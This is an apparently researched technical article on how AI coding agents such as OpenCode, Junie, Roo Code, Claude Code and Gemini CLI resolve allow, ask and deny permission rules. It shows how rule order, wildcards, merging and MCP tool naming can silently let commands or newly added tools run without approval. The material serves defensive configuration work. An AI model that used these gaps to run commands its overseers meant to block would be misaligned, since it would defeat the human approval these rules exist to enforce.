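| Allow, then ask | first match | runs | runs |
| Allow, then ask | last match | prompts | runs |

In general, let a list contain the patterns *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. The rule with pattern *p*ᵢ then decides about

- *M(p*ᵢ*)* \ (*M(p*₁*)* ∪ … ∪ *M(p*ᵢ₋₁*)*) under first match, and
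- *M(p*ᵢ*)* \ (*M(p*ᵢ₊₁*)* ∪ … ∪ *M(p*ₙ*)*) under last match.

Reversing the list and switching the method therefore leaves every decision unchanged. Someone who moves rules from Junie to OpenCode has to reverse the list. They also have to check the wildcards, because `*` matches more text in OpenCode.

Many JavaScript packages have a slash in their names, such as `@types/node`. By JetBrains' description, `*` doesn't match a slash, so the `npm install *` rule in its own example doesn't cover `npm install @types/node`. That command falls through to the allow rule and runs without a prompt. `npm install **` would cover it. JetBrains also says that a plain `npm install` prompts, although the pattern has a space after `install`. Junie may treat the final space and wildcard as optional, as OpenCode does, but the guide doesn't mention this.

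An ask rule in Junie is useful mainly as an exception to a broader allow rule below it. JetBrains' longer sample has a rule that asks before `npm` subcommands beginning with `i`, `u` or `r`, but it changes nothing there because no other rule allows `npm` and the default is already to ask. The rule would matter if somebody later allowed `npm` below it. If they put the allow rule above it, the ask rule would never apply.

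Junie checks each command in a joined line separately, as Codex and Claude Code do, and also checks commands nested inside other commands. A command that spans several lines triggers a prompt unless the line breaks are inside quotation marks or marked as line continuations.

Junie's plugin for code editors instead matches terminal commands with regular expressions, according to JetBrains, and has a "Check Command" button that shows whether the list covers a command. The guide to Junie CLI mentions no such check, so a user has to work out by hand which matching rule comes first.

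### OpenCode's change of method

In 2025, the position of a catch-all rule in OpenCode made no difference, because the code sorted patterns by length and let the longest match decide. Roo Code, another coding agent, does much the same with prefixes. OpenCode's *docs*, a revision of the permission guide from December 2025 or earlier, explained that a specific rule could override `*`, and its samples put `*` sometimes first and sometimes last.

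Take a file with these two rules, in version 1's format:

```json
"bash": {
  "rm *": "deny",
  "*": "allow"
}
```

The old method blocks `rm -r build` because `rm *` is more specific than `*`. Under last match, the same file still looks as if it blocks `rm`, but OpenCode deletes the folder without asking because `*` comes last and matches every command.

OpenCode's documentation once gave a similar list, `"git push": "ask"` followed by `"*": "allow"`, as a way to allow all commands but require approval for pushes. Because the last matching rule wins, pushes run without approval. Reversing the two rules only partly fixes this, because `git push` without a wildcard now matches only the bare command, not `git push origin main`.

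The change most likely came with version 1.1.1, which overhauled the permission system. *v1.1.1* (2026), a page on an independent site about OpenCode, dates that release to January 4. The notes for the following release, 1.1.2, list a fix that made OpenCode evaluate permissions with "rule-based matching instead of wildcard patterns", so last match may have taken full effect only then. The 1.1.1 notes from OpenCode list other changes that could break existing setups but don't mention rule order, and their sample places `*` last. Under the two methods, the sample gives these results:

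| Call | Matching rules in the sample | Longest match | Last match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | `npm *` allow, `*` ask | runs | prompts |
| `rm -r build` | `rm *` deny, `*` ask | blocked | prompts |
| edit `README.md` | `*.md` allow, `*` deny | runs | blocked |
| edit `app.ts` | `*.ts` ask, `*` deny | prompts | blocked |

A user who copied the sample would soon notice the blocked edits and the extra prompts for `npm`. They could easily miss the change to `rm`, because a prompt still appears. But OpenCode's `--auto` option approves every request that the rules don't deny, so the deletion would run with that option on.

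The independent page repeats the shell part of the sample, with `*` at the end, and describes it as blocking dangerous commands automatically. The current guides put the catch-all `*` first, but people may still find the old order in copied configurations.

### When merging changes the order

Applying the last matching rule also caused trouble when OpenCode combined configuration files. Version 1 stores rules as an object, a set of named entries, and OpenCode merged the objects from different files entry by entry. asuffield (2026) reported in *fix*, a change to OpenCode's code, that this merging silently discarded the order in which users wrote their rules.

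This can reverse a decision. Suppose the user's file denies `git push *`, and the project's file allows `*` and then denies `git push *`. Each file blocks pushes on its own. But when a program merges two objects, an entry that appears in both usually keeps its first position. The merged list would then deny `git push *` first and allow `*` second, so the push would run.

OpenCode merged the fix on May 12, 2026. The new code turns each file's rules into a separate layer and places the layers one after another instead of combining entries. In the example, this gives deny, allow, deny, so OpenCode blocks the push. According to a review comment on the change, rules split across several global files could still lose their order, because other code merged those files the old way.

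Sorting can cause the same kind of error in version 1. An author might allow `git *` and then deny `* --force*`, which stops any command with that option. If a formatting tool sorts the entries alphabetically, `* --force*` moves to the top because the asterisk comes before letters. `git *` becomes the last match for `git push --force`, so the command runs.

Version 2 stores the rules in an array, which is an ordered list. OpenCode says in its migration guide that this makes precedence and exceptions explicit. The change should also prevent formatting tools from reordering the rules, since these tools don't normally sort arrays.

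Mistakes in combining rules can also block too much. A user of version 1.14.29 reported that after denying `*` for all tools, they could allow all edits but not edits in `src` alone, even though the allow rule came later. This is only one report, but it shows how such a fault can push people to grant a much broader permission.

### Advantages and risks of ordered rules

Order-based rules are easy to compute because the program goes through one list and needs no priority numbers or measure of how narrow each pattern is. An OpenCode user can write the same nested exceptions for `aws` as in Gemini CLI by putting the broadest rule first and the narrowest last. OpenCode's base policy uses this order too. Its rule requiring approval to read `*.env.*` comes before the rule allowing `*.env.example`, a file that normally contains no real passwords.

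A reviewer can't judge a rule by itself. To know whether a deny rule for `rm *` works, they have to read every later rule in OpenCode, including those from other files, or every earlier rule in Junie.

Under last match, adding a broad allow rule at the end of the list overrides all the stricter rules above it. Under first match, a new rule at the end can't weaken any earlier rule, but a new ask rule there may have no effect because an earlier allow rule already covers the call. First match seems safer when a program keeps adding approvals to the list, since the worst result of a badly placed approval is that the user still gets a prompt.

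Under last match, people who put their most important rules at the top can also have them overridden by later ones. In asuffield's sample configuration, the first layer denies `rm -rf *` under the comment "safety defaults", the second denies every shell command, and the third allows `echo *`. The first layer has no effect as long as the second denies everything. If somebody changes the second layer to ask, `rm -rf build` triggers a prompt instead of being blocked. To keep the block, the author would have to move the `rm -rf *` rule below the other layers.

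## Roo Code: the longest matching prefix decides

Roo Code, a coding agent that ran inside the VS Code editor, applied the narrowest matching rule, which it took to be the longest. A rule for `git push` therefore overrode one for `git`, regardless of their order or which was stricter. Users could write exceptions without tracking priority numbers or positions. This works well for plain prefixes, but with wildcards a longer pattern isn't always narrower. Ranking rules by specificity also doesn't account for who wrote them, which matters when several people write rules.

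### Two lists of prefixes

Roo Code's *Auto-Approving Actions* describes a list of allowed command prefixes and a list of denied ones. Roo Code ran allowed commands without a prompt, rejected denied ones and asked the user about the rest. If a command matched both lists, it compared the longest matching entry from each and ran the command only if the allowed entry was longer.

| Lists | Command | Longest allowed match | Longest denied match | Result |
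|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow `git`, deny `git push` | `git status` | `git` (3 characters) | none | runs |
| Allow `git`, deny `git push` | `git push origin main` | `git` (3) | `git push` (8) | rejected |
| Deny `git`, allow `git status` | `git status --short` | `git status` (10) | `git` (3) | runs |
| Deny `git`, allow `git status` | `git push origin main` | none | `git` (3) | rejected |

IBM's Bob, whose denied list always wins, would give the same results in the first, second and fourth rows but block `git status --short`.

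The second pair of lists is safer than the first. If the agent puts an option between `git` and the subcommand, the command matches only the entry for `git`. Roo Code then runs a push under the first pair. Under the second, it rejects even a harmless `git status` written that way, but the user will notice the rejection.

Roo Code's sample settings combine both approaches. The allowed list contains `echo`, `git` and `npm run`. The denied list contains `*` and the narrower entries `rm`, `sudo`, `git push` and `npm publish`.

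The `*` matches every command, so Roo Code rejects anything the allowed list doesn't cover. This makes the `npm publish`, `rm` and `sudo` entries redundant for now, because no allowed entry matches those commands. They are still worth keeping. If someone later allows `npm`, for example, the longer `npm publish` entry will still block publishing.

The guide lists `git` among its safe prefixes, but if only `git push` is denied, the agent can still discard uncommitted work or delete branches without asking. Codex, by contrast, does not suggest `git` alone as an allow rule.

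A longer allowed entry could also permit some uses of a dangerous command. According to a draft fix from Roo Code's repository, allowing `rm -i`, which asks before each deletion, would override a denied `rm`. But the entry specifies only the first option and accepts any others after it.

### Ties, wildcards and case

When the longest matches in the allowed and denied lists were the same length, the denied entry won. Two plain prefixes of the same length can match the same command only if they are identical, so this rule mostly mattered when a user had put the same text in both lists. It also applied to `*`, so adding `*` to the allowed list in the sample would have changed nothing, as the denied list already contained it.

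The guide describes `*` only as an entry on its own, so Roo Code may have treated `git push *` as ordinary text. If so, someone who copied that pattern from Claude Code into the denied list would have blocked nothing. The plain prefix `git push` was enough to deny push commands.

Some of the guide's recommendations fit prefix matching poorly. For example, it suggests denying `curl | sh`, which is shorthand for downloading a script and running it immediately. A real command would have a web address between `curl` and the `|`, so the prefix `curl | sh` doesn't match it.

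The guide doesn't mention word boundaries or case. Without a word-boundary check, the suggested allowed entry `cat` would also match other programs whose names begin with `cat`. Case matters particularly on Windows, where PowerShell treats `Remove-Item` and `remove-item` as the same command. If Roo Code's matching was case-sensitive, the recommended denied entry `Remove-Item` would not match `remove-item`.

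### What happened to Roo Code

Users have been able to configure the allowed list since version 2.1.8. Roo Code (2025) added the denied list in version 3.23.8 on July 13. Before version 3.26.7, a validation error could let the agent automatically run commands that matched no allowed prefix, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-65946 Detail*.

Roo Code (2026) announced on April 20 that the extension would end on May 15, after more than three million downloads. Its developers no longer believed that code editors were the future of programming. They recommended Cline, the agent Roo Code grew out of. Former contributors continue the extension as Zoo Code, which has a migration guide. Zoo Code started from the same code, so it probably inherited the longest-prefix rule, but anyone who moves a rule file there should check a few overlapping entries.

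### Why length works for prefixes

Pattern *p* is more specific than pattern *q* if *M(p)* is a proper subset of *M(q)*, meaning *q* matches everything *p* matches and at least one other call. For plain prefixes, comparing lengths gives the same answer.

When two different prefixes match the same command, both are its opening text, so the shorter one is also the opening text of the longer one. The longer prefix therefore matches only some of the commands the shorter one matches. For example, `git` matches every command that `git push` matches, plus others such as `git status`. So the longest matching prefix is always the single narrowest one.

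The order of the rules does not affect this result. A formatting tool that sorts entries alphabetically could reverse a decision in OpenCode's version 1, but not in Roo Code. A reviewer still has to read both lists, because a longer entry in either one can override the entry under review.

Comparing lengths isn't enough when a matcher supports both exact and prefix patterns. An exact `read` is narrower than `read*` but one character shorter, so the matcher would choose the broader pattern. If it doesn't count the `*`, the two patterns tie. It therefore needs a separate rule that puts exact matches first.

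Even when a list mixes exact names and trailing wildcards, any two patterns that match the same name either match the same set of names or one is narrower. anyllm_proxy, a program that relays requests between agents and models, supports only these two kinds of pattern but applies the first match. If its list denies `fs_*` and then allows `fs_read`, it blocks `fs_read`. Choosing the most specific match would allow `fs_read` in either order.

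### Wildcards that cross

A pattern with a wildcard in the middle can overlap another pattern without either one containing the other. `git * main` and `git push *` both match `git push origin main`, but only the first matches `git log main` and only the second matches `git push origin dev`. Neither is more specific, so the definition can't be used to choose between them.

Length doesn't settle it either, because both patterns are ten characters long. Suppose an author denies `git push *` and allows a pattern that ends in a branch name. If the longer pattern wins, the result of pushing to that branch depends on how long its name is:

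| Allowed pattern | Length | Length of `git push *` | Push to that branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git * dev` | 9 | 10 | blocked |
| `git * main` | 10 | 10 | depends on the tie-break |
| `git * master` | 12 | 10 | runs |

Nobody who renames a branch expects to change the agent's right to publish to it.

The length of a pattern with a `*` in the middle can be measured in several ways. A small agent toolkit on LM Studio's site treats names without a `*` as exact and says it settles conflicts by longest prefix. One of its example patterns is `mk*s`, which matches `mkfs` and `mke2fs`, two programs for formatting disks. That pattern has four characters, three if the `*` doesn't count, and two before the `*`. Its rank among other patterns can depend on which count is used.

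A common solution is to rank exact matches first, then prefixes from longest to shortest, then all other wildcards. In this version, a prefix is a pattern whose only `*` is at the end, and the strictest decision settles ties:

```python
def rank(pattern):
    star = pattern.find("*")
    if star == -1:
        return (2, 0)        # exact match
    if star == len(pattern) - 1:
        return (1, star)     # prefix: longer text ranks higher
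    return (0, 0)            # any other wildcard

def decide(call, rules, default):
    matching = [r for r in rules if matches(r.pattern, call)]
    if not matching:
        return default
    top = max(rank(r.pattern) for r in matching)
    return strictest(r.decision for r in matching
                     if rank(r.pattern) == top)
```

For `git push origin main`, the prefix `git push *` now takes precedence over `git * main`, whatever the branch is called. This is sensible because a command's first words usually determine what it does.

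A broader pattern can still outrank a narrower one. Suppose an author allows `git *` and denies `git * main`. The denied pattern is narrower, because `git *` matches everything it matches and more. But the ranking puts every prefix above every other wildcard, so the allow rule always overrides the deny rule.

A program can avoid this by testing whether one pattern is broader than another, meaning that it matches everything the other matches and more. The program discards every matching rule that is broader than another matching rule, then applies the strictest decision among the rest. If `*` is the only wildcard, the test needs little extra code. To test whether `git *` is broader than `git * main`, the program matches `git *` against the text `git * main`, treating the `*` in that text as a character that only a wildcard can match. `git *` matches, so the program discards it. `git push *`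 and `git * main` don't match each other's text, so both remain and the deny rule applies.

### The longest match in robots.txt

The standard for robots.txt also uses the longest match. Website owners use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, which pages to leave alone. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, requires crawlers to apply the most specific matching rule, which it defines as the match with the most octets, or bytes (an ordinary letter takes one byte).

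Their example has these two rules:

```text
Allow: /example/page/
Disallow: /example/page/disallowed.gif
```

The first path has 14 octets and the second has 28, so a crawler may fetch everything in the folder except that image. The standard's example of a blocked address ends in `disallow.gif`, apparently a slip. Read literally, the second rule doesn't match that address, so the broader first rule applies and the crawler may fetch it.

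Another of their examples disallows `/`, which covers the whole site, and allows two pages. Denying `*` in Roo Code and allowing a few prefixes works the same way. If the strictest decision won, the crawler couldn't read either page.

Robots.txt also uses `$` to mark the end of a pattern, which Roo Code and Codex can't do. The pattern `/this/path/exactly$` is an exact match, but without the `$` it would be a prefix.

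In robots.txt, an allow rule should win over an equivalent disallow rule, whereas in Roo Code the deny rule wins a tie. Favoring the allow rule suits robots.txt because crawlers may fetch any page that no rule matches. Compliance is also voluntary, and Koster and colleagues write that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". An agent's permission rules are supposed to stop unwanted calls, so a designer who borrows the longest-match rule from robots.txt should let the deny rule win ties.

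A trailing `*` matches nothing extra in robots.txt, where every path is already a prefix, but *robots.txt Testing Tool* explains that it still counts toward the pattern's length. If a site allows `/page` and disallows `/page*`, both patterns match the same addresses, but the second is one octet longer, so the crawler can't fetch them. Without the asterisk, the rules would tie and the crawler could fetch the pages.

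### Specificity and deny rules in a user study

*More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011) tested how well people could set file permissions when more specific rules took precedence and when deny rules did. The details below come from *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009), which appears to report the same study.

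The 54 participants were students in technical subjects who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. Each played a teaching assistant who managed a music department's file server, with about 500 users and groups and about 500 files and folders. The researchers divided them into three groups of 18:

- one used a new interface, a grid that shows in color who can open which file, with specificity deciding conflicts
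- one used the same grid with the conflict rules of Microsoft Windows
- one used the ordinary Windows interface with the Windows rules.

In Windows, a deny rule wins if two rules cover the same file but different users or groups, but a rule for a file overrides a rule for its folder. The researchers' method compared how specific the rules were about both people and files, and applied the deny rule if neither was more specific overall.

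Six of the twelve tasks tested conflicts between rules. For each of the first four, one of the two methods already gave the right result without an extra rule. In the last two, both methods wrongly denied access at the start, so the participant had to fix it. The table shows the percentage of participants who completed each task correctly:

| Task | Specificity, grid | Windows rules, grid | Windows rules, Windows interface |
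|---|---|---|---|
| Charles keeps his own access after joining a group that is denied it | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| Kent loses access after a demotion | 50 | 88 | 78 |
| Lance loses access to a whole folder | 94 | 39 | 0 |
| Adria keeps access to lecture notes | 61 | 83 | 39 |
| Jana gets access despite a group's deny rule | 89 | 11 | 44 |
| Pablo gets access despite a group's deny rule | 72 | 22 | 39 |
| All six | 70.4 | 41.7 | 33.3 |

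Specificity did better on four tasks. The Windows rules did better on Kent's and Adria's tasks when participants used the grid, though the difference for Adria wasn't statistically significant.

Jana's task shows the largest gap. Jana belonged to one group that could open a file and another that couldn't. Under specificity, a participant could click Jana's red square in the grid, which created a rule for her alone and turned the square green. Under the Windows rules, the same click created an allow rule that had no effect, and the square stayed red. The participant had to remove Jana from a group or change the group's rule, which could affect other files or other people.

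Kent's task shows the danger of specificity. He had personal permission to open the attendance and grade files, and his new group was denied access to them. Because his personal rules were narrower, they still applied after his demotion, and half the participants in the specificity group failed to complete the task. A failure on Jana's task usually means that someone can't open a file and complains, while a failure on Kent's can leave someone with access to confidential grades. An average that counts the two equally therefore makes specificity look better than it is, at least where security matters most.

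Lance's task complicates this argument because the Windows rules were more permissive there. One rule denied Lance access to a folder, and another allowed his group to read a file inside it. The first rule covered fewer people and the second covered fewer files, so neither contained the other, as with `git push *` and `git * main`. Windows applied the second rule and let Lance read the file, while the researchers' method applied the first and denied him access. Some of the method's advantage in the study therefore came from denying access in ties rather than from preferring the more specific rule.

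The study did not test rules for AI agents. Its participants worked with named people and files, where it is usually clear which rule is narrower, and the grid showed them the result of each change. Someone editing a list of command patterns seldom sees this. The researchers also had no data on how often each kind of task occurs in practice, and they couldn't test whether people remember the reason for a rule months later. The difficulty of making exceptions probably does carry over to agent rules. The researchers warn that frustrated people may set looser policies than necessary, which is also how agent users end up allowing every command.

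### A narrow exception from the wrong person

Ranking rules by specificity is useful because a narrow allow rule can override a broad ban, but that is also the main objection to it. Suppose an administrator denies `git push` and a project's file allows `git push origin main`. If the program puts all the rules in one list and applies the longest match, the agent can push to `main`, so whoever wrote the project's file has overruled the administrator by writing a longer pattern.

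Exceptions can be safe, as when an administrator deliberately denies `git` but allows `git status`. Comparing patterns by length becomes dangerous when people with different authority wrote them.

The remedy is to rank the sources before comparing patterns. The program looks for a match in the administrator's rules first, then the user's, then the project's. It uses specificity only within the first source that has a match, much as Gemini CLI uses priority numbers within its tiers. Only the administrator can then make exceptions to the administrator's bans.

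As in Gemini CLI, however, the administrator's allow rules also override a user's deny rules. A program can prevent this by finding the most specific rule in each source and then applying the strictest of the results:

| Rules | Command | Specificity alone | Highest source first | Strictest result across sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator denies `git push`, project allows `git push origin main` | `git push origin main` | runs | blocked | blocked |
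| Administrator allows `git`, user denies `git push` | `git push origin main` | blocked | runs | blocked |
| Administrator denies `git` and allows `git status` | `git status` | runs | runs | runs |

The last design seems the best of the three for agents, because a less trusted file can add restrictions but not remove them. Anthropic's Claude Code doesn't let a more specific command rule override a broader one, so it would block all three commands, including the `git status` that the administrator meant to permit. OpenAI's Codex checks whether the user trusts a project before it loads that project's rules for comparison.

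In the last design, if a user's file contains a rule that asks before every command and the program counts it as a match, no allow rule from a project can ever take effect. The program should therefore treat a catch-all ask rule as a default, used only when no narrower rule in any source matches. A catch-all deny rule should still count as a match, because a user who writes one probably wants to block everything that their own exceptions don't cover.

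## Wildcards over tools from MCP servers

Many agents get tools from MCP servers, programs that supply tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server's author names the tools and can add more later, so an allow rule with a wildcard can cover tools that are newer than the rule. Claude Code restricts wildcards in allow rules for MCP tools, while Gemini CLI accepts a wildcard that covers every tool from every server.

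### How a tool gets its name

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server might connect an agent to GitHub, a database or a calendar. The agent's program gets a list of the server's tools, with a name and description for each. Under the protocol, a tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers can each offer a tool named `search`. The specification recommends that programs tell such tools apart, for example by putting a server identifier in front of the name.

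Claude Code and Gemini CLI both include the server's name in the tool's name. For a tool named `get_issue` on a server named `github`, Claude Code uses `mcp__github__get_issue` and Gemini CLI uses `mcp_github_get_issue`. The person who configures the server chooses `github`, and the server's author chooses `get_issue`. A server also reports a name for itself, but the MCP specification advises against relying on it because another server may report the same name.

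A permission rule therefore applies to whichever server has the configured name. In Claude Code, a project can define a server with the same name as one in the user's configuration, and the project's definition takes precedence. If both are named `github`, the user's allow rules for `github` would apply to the project's server. Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a server from a project's file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also warns in its server list when definitions with the same name point to different addresses.

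### When a server adds a tool

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the July 28 revision, allows a server's tool list to change over time. The list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request on the same connection, but it can depend on the user's credentials. The server's author can still add tools in an update.

A server can notify connected programs when its list of tools changes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then fetches the new list without reconnecting, so a tool can appear mid-session. According to *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, Cursor doesn't act on the notification during a session. One participant describes ordinary reasons for a list to grow, such as a server that offers only a login tool until the user signs in.

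Suppose a user connects a server under the name `github`, and three of its tools have names that begin with `get_`. The user checks all three and allows `mcp__github__get_*`. A month later, the server's author adds `get_secrets`, which returns passwords and keys.

| Tool | Allow `mcp__github__get_*` | Allow the first three names exactly |
|---|---|---|
| `get_issue` | runs | runs |
| `get_pull_request` | runs | runs |
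| `get_file` | runs | runs |
| `get_secrets`, added later | runs | prompts |

As with `read*` earlier, the rule now covers another tool although nobody has edited it. Here the user doesn't even have to install anything, because the server's author can add matching names at any time. If *C*ₜ is the set of tools available at time *t*, an exact list *L* matches only *L* ∩ *C*ₜ, so it can lose a tool that the server drops but can never gain a name outside *L*. (The prompt in the last row assumes Claude Code's Manual mode. In auto mode, a classifier would review the call instead.)

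Even an exact list specifies only tool names, so if an update makes `get_file` return more than it used to, both the exact list and the wildcard still allow it. The prefix `get_` is also just a naming convention. A tool named `get_or_create_label` would match the wildcard even though it can change the project.

A wildcard is a reasonable convenience for a server that the user maintains, because the user decides which tools to add. For a server that someone else updates, exact names seem worth the extra effort. They typically require one more approval when a new tool is added, which is when a review is most useful.

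Gemini CLI users can also freeze the tool list. According to Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*, a server's `includeTools` setting lists the exact tools the agent may get from it. If the list contains only the first three tools, `get_secrets` never reaches the model, even when a permission rule allows the whole server. The user gets no prompt and may not learn that the tool exists. If an extension supplies the server and has its own list, Gemini CLI offers only the tools on both lists, so the extension can't restore a tool that the user left out.

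Other options in Gemini CLI approve tools the user has never seen. Its permission prompt offers "Always allow this tool" and "Always allow this server", which covers every tool from that server. The `trust` setting removes all prompts for a server, and Google advises using it only for servers the user completely controls.

Limiting the account behind the server works however the server's author names the tools. In Claude Code, users can fix the set of access rights that the agent requests when it signs in to a server. If a later tool needs more rights, Claude Code signs in again but requests the same set, so the server can still refuse the call.

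### Read-only labels

A server can label each tool with hints about its behaviour, such as `readOnlyHint`, which indicates that the tool doesn't change anything. Gemini CLI's rules can match on this hint. It is more explicit than a name beginning with `get_`, but the server's author writes both, so an allow rule based on either relies on trusting the author.

The specification requires programs to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March 16 post about the labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete files anyway. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a program could use a label it couldn't trust. The designers settled on calling every label a hint and letting each program decide how much weight to give it.

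An allow rule based on a label should therefore also name a server:

```toml
[[rule]]
mcpName = "github"
toolAnnotations = { readOnlyHint = true }
decision = "allow"
priority = 200
```

Without the `mcpName` line, the rule would trust the label from any server the user connects.

Even an accurate label wouldn't help with `get_secrets`, because the tool changes nothing and can correctly be marked read-only. In March, the protocol's contributors were still discussing proposals for labels about secrets and sensitive data. The danger also depends on the agent's other tools, which a label on one tool can't show. A tool that returns passwords is riskier in a session where the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages.

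Many servers don't label their tools, which causes a different problem. The protocol's defaults for an unlabelled tool are the most cautious ones, including that it may be destructive. But according to Gemini CLI's guide, a rule matches only if the labels it lists are present in the tool's metadata. Read literally, this means a deny rule for `destructiveHint = true` would miss a destructive tool with no labels. An allow rule for `readOnlyHint = true` would miss unlabelled tools too, but the only result would be extra prompts for the user.

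### Which wildcards an allow rule accepts

In Claude Code, a deny or ask rule can have a `*` anywhere in a tool's name. An allow rule can have one only after a literal server name:

| Pattern | As a deny or ask rule | As an allow rule |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp__github__get_*` | that server's `get_` tools | that server's `get_` tools |
| `mcp__github__*` | all that server's tools | all that server's tools |
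| `mcp__*__get_*` | `get_` tools from any server | no effect |
| `mcp__*` | all MCP tools | no effect |
| `*` | all tools | no effect |

This fits how Claude Code generally works, with deny rules matching more calls than allow rules do. Each allow rule has to name its server, so a user can't approve tools from servers they haven't chosen yet. The restriction doesn't help with `get_secrets`, though, because that tool comes from a server the rule already names.

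A broad deny rule can close part of that gap. If the user also denies `mcp__*secret*`, Claude Code blocks `get_secrets` and hides it from the model, whichever server supplies it. The pattern would miss a tool named `get_credentials`, so it helps only if the user guesses a word in the tool's name.

Rules for MCP tools also differ from Claude Code's other rules in two ways. A command rule without a wildcard matches one exact command, but `mcp__github` matches every tool from the server, just like `mcp__github__*`. The longer form is easier for a reviewer to understand. Rules in a settings file can't restrict an MCP tool's arguments, because Claude Code skips MCP rules there that have parentheses. A settings file can therefore allow `get_file` but can't limit it to one project's files.

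Claude Code warns at startup about a deny or ask rule that matches no known tool, unless the name in the rule contains an underscore or a `*`. Every MCP tool's full name contains underscores, so a mistyped one triggers no warning. If a user denies `mcp__gihub__*`, for example, the rule blocks nothing on the `github` server. The same can happen with a server configured as `my.server`, because Claude Code replaces the dot with an underscore and the rule has to use `mcp__my_server__*`. Copying the name from the agent's tool list avoids both mistakes.

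Claude Code also treats allow and deny rules differently when an MCP tool replaces a built-in one. In Cowork sessions in Anthropic's desktop app, the agent runs shell commands through `mcp__workspace__bash` instead of the built-in `Bash` tool. A deny rule for all of `Bash` blocks both tools, but an allow rule for `Bash` never applies to `mcp__workspace__bash`. Claude Code reserves the server name `workspace` and skips any configured server that uses it.

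Other products let allow rules cover much more. In Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud services, `*` matches all tools, and Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* lists no exception for allow rules. The agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, as Docker Agent does. Only administrators can write deny and ask rules, but any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation. Under these rules, a user who allowed `*` would override every ask rule in that conversation, though the deny rules would still apply.

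Gemini CLI accepts `*` for every tool, `mcp_*` for every MCP tool and `mcp_*_search` for a tool named `search` on any server. The last form is risky in an allow rule because it also approves `search` on servers that the user connects later, whatever the tool does there. In a deny rule, it doesn't block a tool that does the same job under another name. The guide's example of a rule for all servers is safer because it requires the user's confirmation before every MCP call. Its priority is only 10, so the user can add higher-priority exceptions.

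### Where the server's name ends

A full name such as `mcp_my_server_get_issue` doesn't show where the server's name stops, because the same underscore separates the parts and appears inside them. If the text after the opening `mcp_` contains *k* underscores, there are *k* places to split it. Here there are three:

| Server | Tool |
|---|---|
| `my` | `server_get_issue` |
| `my_server` | `get_issue` |
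| `my_server_get` | `issue` |

Gemini CLI splits the name at the first underscore after `mcp_`, so it reads the server in `mcp_my_server_*` as `my`. If the server is named `my_server`, a deny rule with this pattern may not apply to it. The guide warns that rules can "fail silently" this way and recommends hyphens, as in `my-server`. Underscores in a tool's name cause no trouble because they come after the split.

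Claude Code's double underscore makes such confusion rarer, since a server's name can safely contain single underscores. It can still happen if the name contains two in a row or ends in one. Anthropic's example is a server named `reports__v2`:

| Rule | Matches its tools as an allow rule | Matches its tools as a deny or ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp__reports` | no | yes |
| `mcp__reports__v2` | no | yes |
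| `mcp__reports__v2__*` | yes | yes |

In an allow rule, Claude Code applies the first two patterns only to a server named `reports`. In a deny or ask rule, it also applies them to `reports__v2`. This is cautious, because an ambiguous rule can block the second server's tools but never approve them.

This is a problem for someone who has both servers and wants to deny only `reports`. Anthropic suggests writing one rule for each `reports` tool or renaming a server. Renaming is safer because exact deny rules would miss any tool that `reports` adds later.

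A rule format can avoid the problem by storing the server and the tool in separate fields. Gemini CLI does this with `mcpName`, which its guide recommends over wildcards in full names. The three original tools from the earlier example fit in one rule:

```toml
[[rule]]
mcpName = "github"
toolName = ["get_issue", "get_pull_request", "get_file"]
decision = "allow"
priority = 200
```

A server named `my` with a tool named `server_get_issue` produces the same full name as a server named `my_server` with a tool named `get_issue`. A program that compares the server and tool fields separately can distinguish the two because it doesn't have to split the full name. When a rule uses `mcpName`, its `toolName` field must contain the short name, so anyone converting an old rule has to remove the `mcp_github_` prefix.

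Separate fields for the server and tool fully solve the problem only if the program also keeps the two parts of each call separate. According to its guide, Gemini CLI can combine `mcpName` and `toolName` into one full name internally, and the warning about underscores appears in the section that recommends `mcpName`. Gemini CLI records which server each full name came from, so it could check the server without splitting the name. The guide doesn't explain whether the rules use that record, so server names without underscores are still safer.

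## sudo, AWS and OAuth: three older answers

Administrators were choosing between exact names and wildcards long before AI agents existed. The choice arose in sudo, which lets people run selected commands with another user's rights; in AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), which controls access to Amazon's cloud services; and in OAuth, which lets people sign in to one service with an account from another. OAuth's standard now requires exact matching. The developers of a new version of sudo banned wildcards in arguments but later had to bring one back.

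### What a bare command allows in sudo

On Linux and similar systems, the root account can change anything on the machine. With sudo, an administrator can let someone run specific commands as root by listing them in a file called sudoers, and sudo refuses everything else. It usually asks for a password first, but only to confirm who is typing. Nobody reviews the command, so sudo has no real equivalent of an ask rule.

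According to the sudoers manual, as published by Arch Linux, an entry that names only a program lets the user run it with any arguments. If the entry also lists arguments, the user's arguments must match them. An empty pair of quotation marks means that the user may give no arguments at all. For `apt`, which installs and removes software, the entries work like this:

| Entry | `apt` | `apt upgrade` | `apt upgrade --yes` | `apt remove nginx` |
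|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/usr/bin/apt` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `/usr/bin/apt ""` | yes | no | no | no |
| `/usr/bin/apt upgrade` | no | yes | no | no |
| `/usr/bin/apt upgrade *` | no | no | yes | no |

The first entry is an implicit prefix match that ends at a word boundary, like `["apt"]` in Codex. Someone used to Claude Code, where `Bash(apt)` matches only the bare command, could easily misread it and let a colleague install or remove any software on the machine. An entry that lists an argument is no longer a prefix match, whereas a longer pattern in Codex still is. The `""` marks the end of a command, which Codex rules can't do.

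The last row misses a plain `apt upgrade` because sudo joins the arguments into one string before comparing them, and the pattern requires a space after `upgrade`. GitLab's `npm publish *` had the same gap. But a `*` that is the entry's only argument also matches a command with no arguments, because sudo compares the program and its arguments separately, as todd explains in a mailing-list reply in *A question on the same formatted glob, working differently between users*.

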